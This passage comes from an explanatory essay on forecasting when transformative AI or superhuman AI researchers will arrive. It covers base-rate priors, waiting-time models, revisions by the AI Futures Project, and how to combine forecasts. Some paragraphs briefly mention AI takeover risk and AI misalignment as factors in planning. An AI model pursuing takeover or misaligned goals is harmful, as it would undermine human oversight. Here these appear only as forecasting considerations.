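| 1 (Cotra's formula) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
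| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

The first row is the same as Amdahl's law with half of the work accelerated. With ten times the labour, the highest and lowest speed-ups differ by a factor of 2.4, and the uncertainty in present measurements could largely hide that difference. With a thousand times the labour, they differ by a factor of more than 100. Today's data are therefore of little use for predicting the speed-up that a SAR would bring.

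*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In its main model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so AI could keep improving itself without being held back by computing power. But if progress requires experiments as large as the newest models, computing power could still limit it. Four companies are a small sample, and none of the data come from a period when AI did much of the research.

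GovAI lists several ways around a shortage of computing power. Researchers could learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, use better software to run experiments with less computing power, or look for improvements that need no experiments at all. Each of these is a research problem that AI might help to solve. A forecaster can look for early evidence by checking how often an improvement found in a small model also works in a large one. If it usually does, a company with a fixed number of chips can test many more ideas, and a research obstacle that appears late is more likely to take months than years to overcome.

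## Revising the estimate as time passes

A forecaster who made an estimate in 2025 has to reconsider it in 2026, even if the only news is that the technology hasn't arrived. Another year without it can make its arrival look further away or closer, depending on what the forecaster believed at the start.

### Seventy years without AGI

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since about 1956. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of success from a record like this. If we treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume that before the first trial every chance between 0 and 100% is equally likely, then after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 / (n + 2). After seventy failures, the chance of success is 1/72, or 1.4%, in the next year and about 12% in the next ten.

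*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains why Laplace's rule gives figures that are too high. The rule gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success, so someone using it in 1956 with one-year trials would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which shouldn't matter. It rises to 99% with monthly trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

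Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose f, the chance that the very first trial succeeds. After n failures,

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/f + n)

This rule treats the forecaster's initial belief as one imaginary success in 1/f imaginary trials, then adds the real failures. If the initial annual chance f is 1/300 and the number of failed years n is 70, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%. The chance of no success in the next ten years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or 2.6%.

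| First-trial probability | Chance for the first year | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Chance for the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 50% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1% | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.33% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years without AGI reduce the yearly chance under Laplace's rule by a factor of 36, but they reduce the chance in the 1/300 row by only a fifth. The lack of AGI so far is therefore weak evidence against its arriving soon, unless one had expected it to be easy. People who give a very low probability for the next decade must be relying mostly on a prior belief that AGI would take centuries.

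Davidson's endpoint is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He chose f by looking at other ambitious projects, such as 11 major technologies that researchers had set out to develop, which took a median of 75 years. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society. He favours values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, but calls all his arguments for this range fairly weak.

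### Counting research or computation instead of years

A year in which ten thousand people work on AI is probably worth more than a year in which a hundred do. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, or in the largest amount of computation used to train one AI system. When trials are this small, the formula for the chance of success over some period simplifies to

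new input / (input for even odds + past input + new input)

The first term in the denominator is the amount of input that the forecaster would originally have expected to give AGI a 50% chance. If input is measured in calendar years and f = 1/300, the probability is 10 / (300 + 70 + 10), which is again 2.6%.

For research, Davidson assumed that an ordinary field grows 4.3% a year and that AI research grows 11%. A year of AI research then contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year in an ordinary field. The past 70 years count as 174 ordinary years and the next ten as 25, so the chance for the decade is 25 / (300 + 174 + 25), or 5%. If work done by AI systems also counted as research, and helped increase the total research ever done tenfold within the decade, the chance would be about 10%.

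One of Davidson's computation-based methods starts counting at 10²¹ operations, roughly what it takes to run a human brain for two weeks. It gives AGI even odds by 10⁴¹ operations, 20 factors of ten later, which is an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ operations, and the record grows a thousandfold over the next ten years. Six factors of ten have then been tried without producing AGI and three more will be, so the chance of AGI in those ten years is 3 / (20 + 6 + 3), or 10%. If growth is only tenfold, the chance falls to under 4%. Someone who had expected even odds at 10²⁴ operations, the computation in a person's first thirty years, would get 3 / (3 + 6 + 3), or 25%, for thousandfold growth.

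In 2021 Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he measured the effort to develop it in years, 8% in research and 15% in computation. He combined these methods, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and got 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%.

All these calculations ignore how capable current AI is. Davidson listed this as a weakness of the method and thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the AI of 2021 was so far from AGI. Now that AI does part of the research at leading companies, this omission probably makes the near-term probabilities too low.

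The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is also unrealistic, since an invention that needs several steps can't arrive in the first year. Davidson tested a model with steps that researchers had to complete in order. Its yearly chance of success started much lower than his simpler model's, but was within a factor of two of it after a few decades, because the model didn't include information about how many steps remained. A forecaster who knows that researchers have completed some of the steps can do better.

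Davidson meant the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence. A 2.6% chance means odds of 10 to 369. If what we know about current AI is thirty times as likely when AGI is less than ten years away as when it isn't, the odds become 300 to 369, or a 45% chance. The estimate then depends much more on whether thirty is the right number than on the seventy years of failure.

### The hope function

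Each failure makes success on the next trial less likely in Davidson's model, but more likely in a search with a limited number of places to look. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, use the example of a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and, if it is there, is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers.

The easiest way to solve the problem is to imagine two extra locked drawers that stand for everywhere else the letter could be. Each of the ten drawers then has a 10% chance of holding the letter. After k drawers in the desk turn out to be empty, 10 − k equally likely places remain, and 8 − k of them are in the desk. So the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − k) / (10 − k), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1 / (10 − k).

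| Empty drawers | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Few people see that one chance falls while the other rises. Falk and her co-authors gave 61 students this problem and a similar one about a late bus. Only 12 got both directions right, and none of those asked for numbers got all three right for either chance. About two-thirds of the answers kept one figure fixed, either the 80% for the desk or the 10% for each drawer. In a later test, the researchers included a drawing of the two locked drawers, and 18 of 54 students solved the desk problem. None of the 54 then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure.

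Now suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a SAR will arrive between 2027 and 2034, with each year equally likely. The other 20% covers a later arrival or none, perhaps because current methods lack an essential idea. If there is still no SAR at the end of 2030, the chance of one by 2034 should fall from 80% to 67%, while the chance of one in 2031 should rise from 10% to 17%. The forecast can therefore be doing badly even though a SAR has become more likely within the next year.

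This works only if the forecaster has fixed the number of drawers. A forecaster who extends the period by a year whenever a year passes without a SAR will never lower the overall chance. The example also assumes that the forecaster learns nothing about the other drawers from finding one empty, whereas a year of AI research usually gives some evidence of how much work remains.

### How long a late project still has to run

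If an event has a known, constant chance of happening in each short period, the wait follows an exponential distribution, and the expected remaining time stays the same however long the wait has already lasted. Someone who expected to wait ten years and has already waited ten should expect to wait ten more, so the predicted date moves a year later with each year that passes.

A Pareto distribution has a fat tail. The chance that the wait T exceeds t is (m/t)^α, where m is the shortest possible wait. If the event hasn't happened by time t, and α is greater than 1,

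expected remaining time = t / (α − 1)

The longer the wait has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. But if there is a firm final deadline, the expected remaining wait gets shorter as time passes. The last column of the table shows the case where the event is certain to happen within 40 years and equally likely at any time in that period.

| Years already waited | Exponential with a mean of 10 | Pareto, α = 2 | Pareto, α = 3 | Certain within 40 years |
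|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 more | 10 more | 5 more | 15 more |
| 20 | 10 more | 20 more | 10 more | 10 more |
| 30 | 10 more | 30 more | 15 more | 5 more |

Flyvbjerg's group found an exponent of 3.3 for late IT projects, which corresponds to an α of 2.3 because their exponent equals α + 1. We should therefore expect an IT project that was supposed to take 10 months and has already taken 20 to need about 15 more (20 / 1.3). This can be true even if projects don't get harder with age, because the easy ones have already finished and a project that is still running is probably one of the hard ones.

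Davidson's model has an even fatter tail, and its expected wait is infinite, but its median wait is finite. With f = 1/300, the median was 299 years in 1956 and is 369 years now. Each year without success makes the median remaining wait a year longer, and that wait is counted from a year later, so the median date becomes two years later. The predicted dates for fusion moved later at about that rate between 1992 and 2002.

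### Remaining time when progress accelerates

If AI speeds up its own development, the remaining wait could shrink quickly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model of this process, in which each improvement arrives after a random wait and multiplies the AI's capability. In the accelerating case, better AI shortens the average wait for the next improvement, and capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Nothing real can become infinite, so that date only marks where the model breaks down. The paper calculates how uncertain the date is.

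In one version of the model, every improvement doubles capability and the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average. The average time to the endpoint is 19 months, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. Once the expected time for the next doubling falls to one month, the average remaining time is 4.2 months, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1. The range is much narrower in months but just as wide relative to the average remaining time. Even someone who knew the model's settings exactly would be unsure of the remaining time by a factor of three until the end.

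While no improvement arrives, the expected remaining time stays constant, so the predicted date moves one day later each day. When an improvement arrives, the date jumps earlier. A forecast that drifts later for months and then suddenly moves much earlier may therefore have been reasonable throughout.

Waiting for clear evidence of acceleration would use up most of the available time. By the paper's approximate formula, an observer who saw every doubling would need about eight of them to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate. By then, only about 11% of the expected time would remain. To be ready in time with 95% probability, a response that takes twelve months to prepare has to begin while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time is already shorter than that at the start, so even an immediate response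 would begin too late.

Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback produces the long delays. Li and his co-authors took a published range for this strength and found a 74% chance that it was high enough for runaway acceleration. Even assuming that it is, and using a simpler version without random waits, they got a median wait of 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The expected wait is infinite. If the endpoint had not been reached after five years, the chance of waiting at least another five would be about half.

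These figures are not meant as forecasts of AI development. The model assumes that there are no setbacks, that improvements are independent of one another, and that each improvement helps with research immediately. In a variant where improvements take a fixed time to deploy, however short, capability still grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. An unlisted obstacle that caused such a delay would therefore keep the model from reaching infinite capability, but would not prevent rapid progress.

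### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates often and published its reasons. The first four rows of the table come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which gives the forecasters' median dates for AGI (meaning TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Endpoint | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
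| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

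During the first nine months, Kokotajlo's expected wait grew from about three years to five and Lifland's from about six to nine. Very little of this increase came from time passing without AGI. If a forecaster had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in those nine months and it didn't arrive, their median would move only to the date that had previously been their 52.5th percentile.

Changes to the models and new evidence had a larger effect. In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later because of corrections to the "AI 2027" model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November, early results from the replacement model added two more years to his estimate. Kokotajlo moved his date to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and by November he thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

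Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old *most likely* year, 2027, with the new model's output or Kokotajlo's new median. A reader then asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could grow if progress looked slow, because the probability would spread over more distant years. Uncertainty can grow in the same way under a Pareto distribution.

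In 2026 the dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that by April they had newer measurements from METR and results for three more models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two methods, one based on revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Both gave dates similar to those from time horizons, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging.

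The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%, but Lifland and colleagues now expected one in 2027. They inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from the report. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the boldest, that speed-up had less than a 4% chance.

Such a surprise should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the model, under which the observed speed-up had a 4% chance, and gave the other 10% to an unspecified alternative under which it had a 40% chance. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding chance yields 0.036 for the model and 0.04 for the alternative, so the alternative is now slightly more likely. But METR's figure is uncertain, and an actual speed-up of 1.2 would have been much less surprising. The calculation also doesn't show whether the alternative implies an earlier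 date, because AI could have become useful for research sooner than expected and the final stage could still be hard.

Three revisions toward later dates followed by three toward earlier ones may look like overreaction. One test for overreaction is whether the forecaster could have predicted the direction of the next revision. Someone who gives a SAR a 40% chance by 2030, but expects to say 60% next month, should say 60% now. Six revisions are too few to tell whether Kokotajlo and Lifland failed this test. They show that an estimate of the remaining time can change by years within a few months, so readers should check the date of any estimate.

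### Signs to record in advance

Forecasters can more easily revise an estimate fairly if they have written down beforehand what would change it. Sarma and colleagues recommend specific triggers, and would reconsider later arrival dates if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. They also think annual reviews are too infrequent if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

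The forecaster can also decide the size of a revision in advance. Suppose someone gives a SAR a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. They think there is an 80% chance that AI will be doing half of the research at some company by the end of 2027 if a SAR is going to arrive by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance if it isn't. They should then raise their estimate to 80% if AI is doing that much research by the end of 2027, and lower it to 20% if it isn't. Anyone who disagrees can dispute those numbers before the result is known.

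Written predictions also make errors easier to find. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares new results with an earlier prediction that AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long. Without the earlier figure, people might have said that everyone knew AI was better at work it could check, and missed the error.

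For unlisted obstacles, a forecaster should keep three records:

- **New obstacles at each milestone.** In the earlier example with invented data, the forecaster expected 1.4 unlisted obstacles at the next milestone. If none appear there, the same method gives 7/6, or about 1.2, for the one after. If four appear, it gives 11/6, or about 1.8.
- **The time needed to clear each one.** If obstacles used to take a year and now take three months, the allowance should shrink even if their number stays the same. Unsolved obstacles belong in this record too, with the time spent on them so far.
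- **Listed obstacles that never appeared.** For each entry, the forecaster needs to write down when the obstacle should show itself. Otherwise, nobody can tell an obstacle that doesn't exist from one that AI developers haven't reached yet.

People who keep only the first two records will tend to make their forecasts too late, since they count every unpleasant surprise and no pleasant ones. Suppose that 10 listed obstacles should have appeared by now and that 4 never did. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next listed obstacle doesn't exist at (4 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 42%. If three obstacles remain on the list, clearing them one after another at eight months each would take 24 months if they all exist, but the expected delay is only 14 months. Adding the 8.4 months allowed for unlisted obstacles in the earlier example brings the total to 22.4 months, so the forecaster should move the expected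 date slightly earlier than the original list implied.

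## Combining the methods into one forecast

Trends, step lists and base rates can give very different dates for the same event. A forecaster who doesn't fully trust any of them can convert each method's estimate into probabilities, give each method a weight and take the weighted average.

### Making the estimates comparable

All the estimates must be for the same endpoint. If a trend gives a date for an Automated Coder and a step list gives one for a SAR, the forecaster has to add the estimated time from Automated Coder to SAR to the trend's date before averaging.

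The estimates also need to assume the same conditions, and even one small team can get this wrong. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that their supplementary notes implied an allowance for government slowdowns, although some of the team had explicitly assumed there would be none. All their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Base rates need particular care because the record of past technologies includes projects that governments stopped. To match a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown, the forecaster can count such a project only up to the year it stopped, as survival analysis does with unfinished projects.

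Finally, each method has to give the probability that transformative AI will arrive by each of several dates. A single date such as "2029" could mean a 90% chance by then or a 30% chance.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of reaching a SAR by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040, assuming no deliberate slowdown. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Method | Weight | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 | After 2040 or never |
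|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, including AI's help with research | 0.45 | 45% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| Step list with an allowance | 0.35 | 20% | 55% | 85% | 15% |
| Base rates | 0.20 | 2% | 8% | 25% | 75% |
| Weighted average | | 28% | 57% | 78% | 22% |

The calculation for 2030 is

0.45 × 80% + 0.35 × 55% + 0.20 × 8% = 36% + 19.25% + 1.6% ≈ 57%

If the probability between 2027 and 2030 is spread evenly, the median is about April 2030.

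These figures still assume no slowdown. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a substantial slowdown before 2030, and that in that case a SAR would have only a 15% chance of arriving by the end of that year. The overall chance is 0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 44%. Publishing both the 57% and the 44% helps, since people who agree about the technology may disagree about politics.

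### Which input matters most

The easiest way to find out how much the combined forecast depends on each method is to remove one method at a time and divide its weight among the others in proportion to their own weights.

| Version | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods | 28% | 57% | 78% |
| No base rates (weights 0.56 and 0.44) | 34% | 69% | 91% |
| No step list | 32% | 58% | 73% |
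| No trend | 13% | 38% | 63% |
| All three, equally weighted | 22% | 48% | 68% |

Removing the trend changes the 2030 figure most, lowering it by 19 percentage points, but the trend also has the largest weight. Base rates have a larger effect per unit of weight. Moving 0.1 of weight from base rates to the other two methods raises the figure by about 6 points, while moving 0.1 away from the trend lowers it by about 4. The step list has almost no effect on the 2030 figure because its estimate is close to the average of the other two.

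The base-rate estimate affects the forecast much less than its weight does. Doubling the estimate from 8% to 16% would add only 1.6 points to the 2030 figure. Choosing a different reference class could therefore change the forecast less than rounding the weight differently.

Base rates also affect the chance of a late date much more than they affect the median. Dropping them moves the median about eleven months earlier, to May 2029, but cuts the chance of "after 2040 or never" from about 22% to under 10%. Base rates have a fifth of the weight but contribute two-thirds of that 22%.

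### What the weights mean

A weight can be interpreted as the chance that its method is the right one to trust. A weight of 0.20 on base rates then means a 20% chance that the trend and the step list are both badly wrong, perhaps because current methods can't produce a SAR at all. Erdil reasoned similarly when he gave a 50% chance that models based on computing power had missed something important.

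With this interpretation, the weights change automatically as time passes. If 2027 ends without a SAR, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability its method gave to that outcome: 55% for the trend, 80% for the step list and 98% for base rates. After rescaling to add up to 1, the weights are 0.34, 0.39 and 0.27. The chance of a SAR by the end of 2030 falls from 57% to 40%. A trend forecast that fails therefore loses influence without anyone having to judge how much to discount it.

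One objection to including base rates in the average is that they leave out everything known about current AI. Davidson meant his base rates as a starting point, to be adjusted using other evidence. A forecaster who has already used them that way inside another method should exclude them from the average, or weight them only by the chance that the other evidence is misleading.

### Research on combining forecasts

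Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than 50 years of research in *Forecast combinations* and conclude that combined forecasts are substantially more accurate on average than the forecasts that go into them. They also describe a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages often beat elaborate weights that should in theory be better. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, a simple equal-weight average came third on yearly data.

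This is partly because weights based on past accuracy have to be estimated from limited data, which adds errors. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also warns that more sophisticated methods often overfit, meaning they match the quirks of past data and then predict badly.

In the worked example, equal weights would lower the 2030 figure to 48%, so anyone who uses unequal weights should explain why. But most research on combining forecasts concerns quantities such as economic growth, for which forecasters had many past results and often used methods of similar quality. Wang and colleagues note that including inaccurate forecasts can make the average worse. Their review is a good reason not to calculate weights to two decimal places, but it doesn't show that each method should get a third of the weight.

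Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgment, developed a way to weight experts by their performance. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) describes how his model gives no weight to experts who predict badly. AI forecasters can't yet do this properly for their main question because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. Forecasters do have scores for their predictions of test results and revenue, but the people who were right about the economy badly underestimated progress in mathematics, so skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another.

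Little is known about how accurate technology forecasts are over several decades. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel judged fewer than half of them good, timely forecasts. The forecasts about computers and communications did much better, at about 80%, probably because steady trends made them easier. This is a reason to give trends a large weight when forecasting AI, although Kahn and Wiener were mostly predicting products, whereas transformative AI could replace the people who design products.

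### Averaging probabilities, odds or dates

People sometimes average dates instead of probabilities, which can give an answer that no method supports. Suppose one method gives a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2030, and another gives a median of 2050 and an interval from 2040 to 2070. Averaging the dates gives a median of 2039 and an interval from mid-2033 to 2050. This implies less than a 10% chance by 2030, although the first method gives 90%. Averaging the probabilities gives at least 45%.

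Averaging dates also fails when a method allows that a SAR may never arrive. If a method gives a SAR only a 70% chance of ever arriving, there is no date by which arrival is 90% likely, so the methods' 90% dates can't be averaged.

Studies disagree about whether to average probabilities or quantiles (here, the dates at which each forecast reaches a given probability). *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean but that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower range. It uses professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation to argue that the narrower forecast can be better. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, analyzes 49 studies of expert judgment and reaches the opposite conclusion. A standard statistical test rejected the accuracy of averaged quantiles in 28 of the studies, compared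 with 3 for performance-based weights. Cooke was testing a rival to his own method, but the difference is large. The case for averaging probabilities is stronger for transformative AI than for next year's inflation, because the methods for forecasting AI disagree by decades and some allow for it never arriving.

Another option is to average the logarithms of the odds. In the worked example, this gives about 21% by 2027, 55% by 2030 and 85% by 2040. The 2030 figure hardly changes, but very early and very late arrival both become less likely. Which average is better depends on why the methods disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The essay recommends the ordinary average, 5.5%, over the log-odds average, 3.2%. But if each expert has evidence that the other lacks, an ordinary average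 can be too cautious. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example in which the combined evidence makes one possibility almost certain, but an ordinary average gives it only 49.98%.

AI forecasters mostly see the same public evidence but disagree about how to interpret it. This is close to not knowing which forecaster to trust, so the ordinary average of their forecasts is a sensible default.

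### Counting the same delay twice

Averaging the trend and step-list forecasts does not count data shortages twice, even if both allow for them, because each is a complete forecast. Double counting happens when a forecaster adds an allowance for a problem to a forecast that already accounts for it.

Forecasters usually make this mistake at the end. Suppose a forecaster has 57% for 2030 and moves every date back by two years because projects run late. The 2030 figure falls to about 37%, but this counts delays twice, since all three methods already allow for them.

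Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a trend already includes a delay. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead worries that AI's poor judgment and misalignment could hold back an Automated Coder. He notes that the trend should already reflect these problems, because they have limited how much AI speeds up programmers so far. But if judgment and alignment improve more slowly than AI's technical skills, they could become a larger obstacle and slow the trend. An extra allowance should cover only that slowdown.

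Halstead also shows how to state an adjustment clearly. His model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, listing unknown unknowns among his reasons. Because he reports both sets of figures, readers who disagree with his adjustment can make their own.

To detect double counting, a forecaster can list every delay and write down where the forecast allows for it. The forecaster can also remove the allowances one at a time to see how much each one changes the final answer. If removing the step list's allowance would raise its figure for 2030 to 70%, and the combined figure from 57% to 62%, the allowance is lowering the final answer by 5 points. Anyone who wants to lower it further should be able to name a reason that isn't already on the list.

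*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that a linear pool, a weighted average of probability distributions, tends to be more spread out than the forecasts it combines. This helps if those forecasts were too narrow, but if each method already has a wide range to allow for unknown obstacles, the average may be too wide.

### Methods that share assumptions

Agreement between methods is much less impressive when they depend on the same assumptions. If n equally accurate methods have errors with a correlation of ρ, then

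variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where σ² is the variance of one method's error. Averaging three independent methods reduces the typical error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.8, it reduces the error by only 7%, so three methods are barely better than one.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, revenue and programmers' productivity "independently" gave him basically the same date for an Automated Coder, and he became slightly more confident as a result. But the agreement was weak evidence that the model was right, because all three estimates set the value of one input in the same model, and he had chosen the numbers for all of them. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple version before choosing some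 of his. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues reported an acceleration that was very unlikely even under Kokotajlo's version of the model.

A forecaster can test whether the methods are independent by changing one assumption and seeing which forecasts change. If slower growth in computing power delays the forecasts from both the trend and the step list by three years, the two methods are not independent on that point. The forecaster should also calculate how much the combined forecast would change if both methods were wrong together. If the chance of a SAR by 2030 were 20% under both, the weighted average would fall from 57% to 18%.

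### Hidden late dates and convenient choices

Some published medians leave out the cases in which AI never arrives. Suppose a model runs 1,000 simulations, 400 of which end without reaching a SAR, and the median date among the other 600 is 2032. Only 300 of the 1,000 runs reach a SAR by 2032, so the chance of one by then is 30%, not 50%. Readers can check for this by asking the forecaster how much probability falls after the last simulated date. If the forecaster can't answer, the median may cover only the runs that reached a SAR.

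A forecaster who didn't set the criteria for a reference class in advance may have chosen the class for the date it gives. Readers can check by asking which other classes the forecaster tried and rejected.

The same applies to weights, which offer more room for convenient choices. Replacing the 8% base rate for 2030 with 2% lowers the combined figure by about one point, whereas raising the weight on base rates from 0.20 to 0.40 lowers it to 45%. A forecaster who chooses the weights last can get almost any date between the earliest and latest the methods give, so forecasters should choose the weights before seeing the results.

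### Planning across a wide range of dates

In "Broad Timelines", published by Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord gives two reasons to plan for a wide range of dates. One is that well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that their equally informed peers see the matter more clearly. The other is that the experts' own ranges are wide. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which amounts to averaging their probabilities, would be a reasonable choice.

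Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast to show the risk of planning around one date. The forecast at the time implied a 28% chance of top-expert AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. The next term was the most likely, but on that forecast a government that prepared only for that term had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

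He warns officials not to respond to this uncertainty by choosing whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He also warns against waiting until the date is clear, which may not happen until it is too late to prepare. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival. People already working on AI risk may instead focus too much on early arrival and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or building an institution. Plans for the 2030s should also depend less on which companies and politicians are powerful today.

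Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. In March he gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the same reasoning, a five-year project needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as one that takes effect immediately.

The answer is less favourable with the combined forecast from the worked example, which gives about a 59% chance of a SAR by the end of 2031. A five-year project starting now would keep about 41% of its expected value if a SAR made it useless, so it would need to be about 2.4 times as valuable as the immediate one. For someone who gives a 90% chance of a SAR arriving within five years, the project would need to be ten times as valuable. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that some long projects have 10 or 100 times the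 impact of short ones.

### The objection that early arrival matters more

The best objection is that even if Ord's wide range is right, people should not divide their effort according to the probabilities. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have prepared, the danger may be greater, and it is easier to see what would help because the world will have changed less. Suppose early arrival has a 40% chance and late arrival 60%, but an hour of work does three times as much good if AI comes early. Work aimed at early arrival is then worth 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, compared with 0.6 for work aimed at late arrival, so early arrival deserves more attention even though it is less likely.

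METR's November report made this objection more urgent. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. He argues that most non-technical people working on AI safety are pursuing plans that won't produce results within 6 to 12 months. He thinks they should instead try to secure a pause or a much slower pace of development in that time, by persuading AI companies or California's government, or Congress if there is a serious enough incident.

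Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replies that later arrival has advantages too, such as more time to train researchers, raise money and learn what works. It also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research were fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

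The note concludes that researchers and policy experts who can start immediately may do the most good by preparing for early arrival. Donors may do more by preparing for somewhat later dates, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. For work on improving a future without a takeover, the note favours preparing for arrival more than ten years away. These rough estimates depend on contestable judgments, such as how bad greater Chinese influence would be. Still, they show that the factor of three in the example can't be the same for everyone.

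Ord concedes that work aimed at early arrival is more neglected and more concrete. He answers that people can specialise: those who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it. That is a good answer for a large community, but it doesn't tell an individual which group to join. Ord was speaking in July, before METR's report. If he now raised his five-year probability from 20% to 50%, a five-year project would have to be twice as valuable as an immediate one, instead of 1.25 times. That would rule out some books but few of the projects he thinks have ten times the impact.
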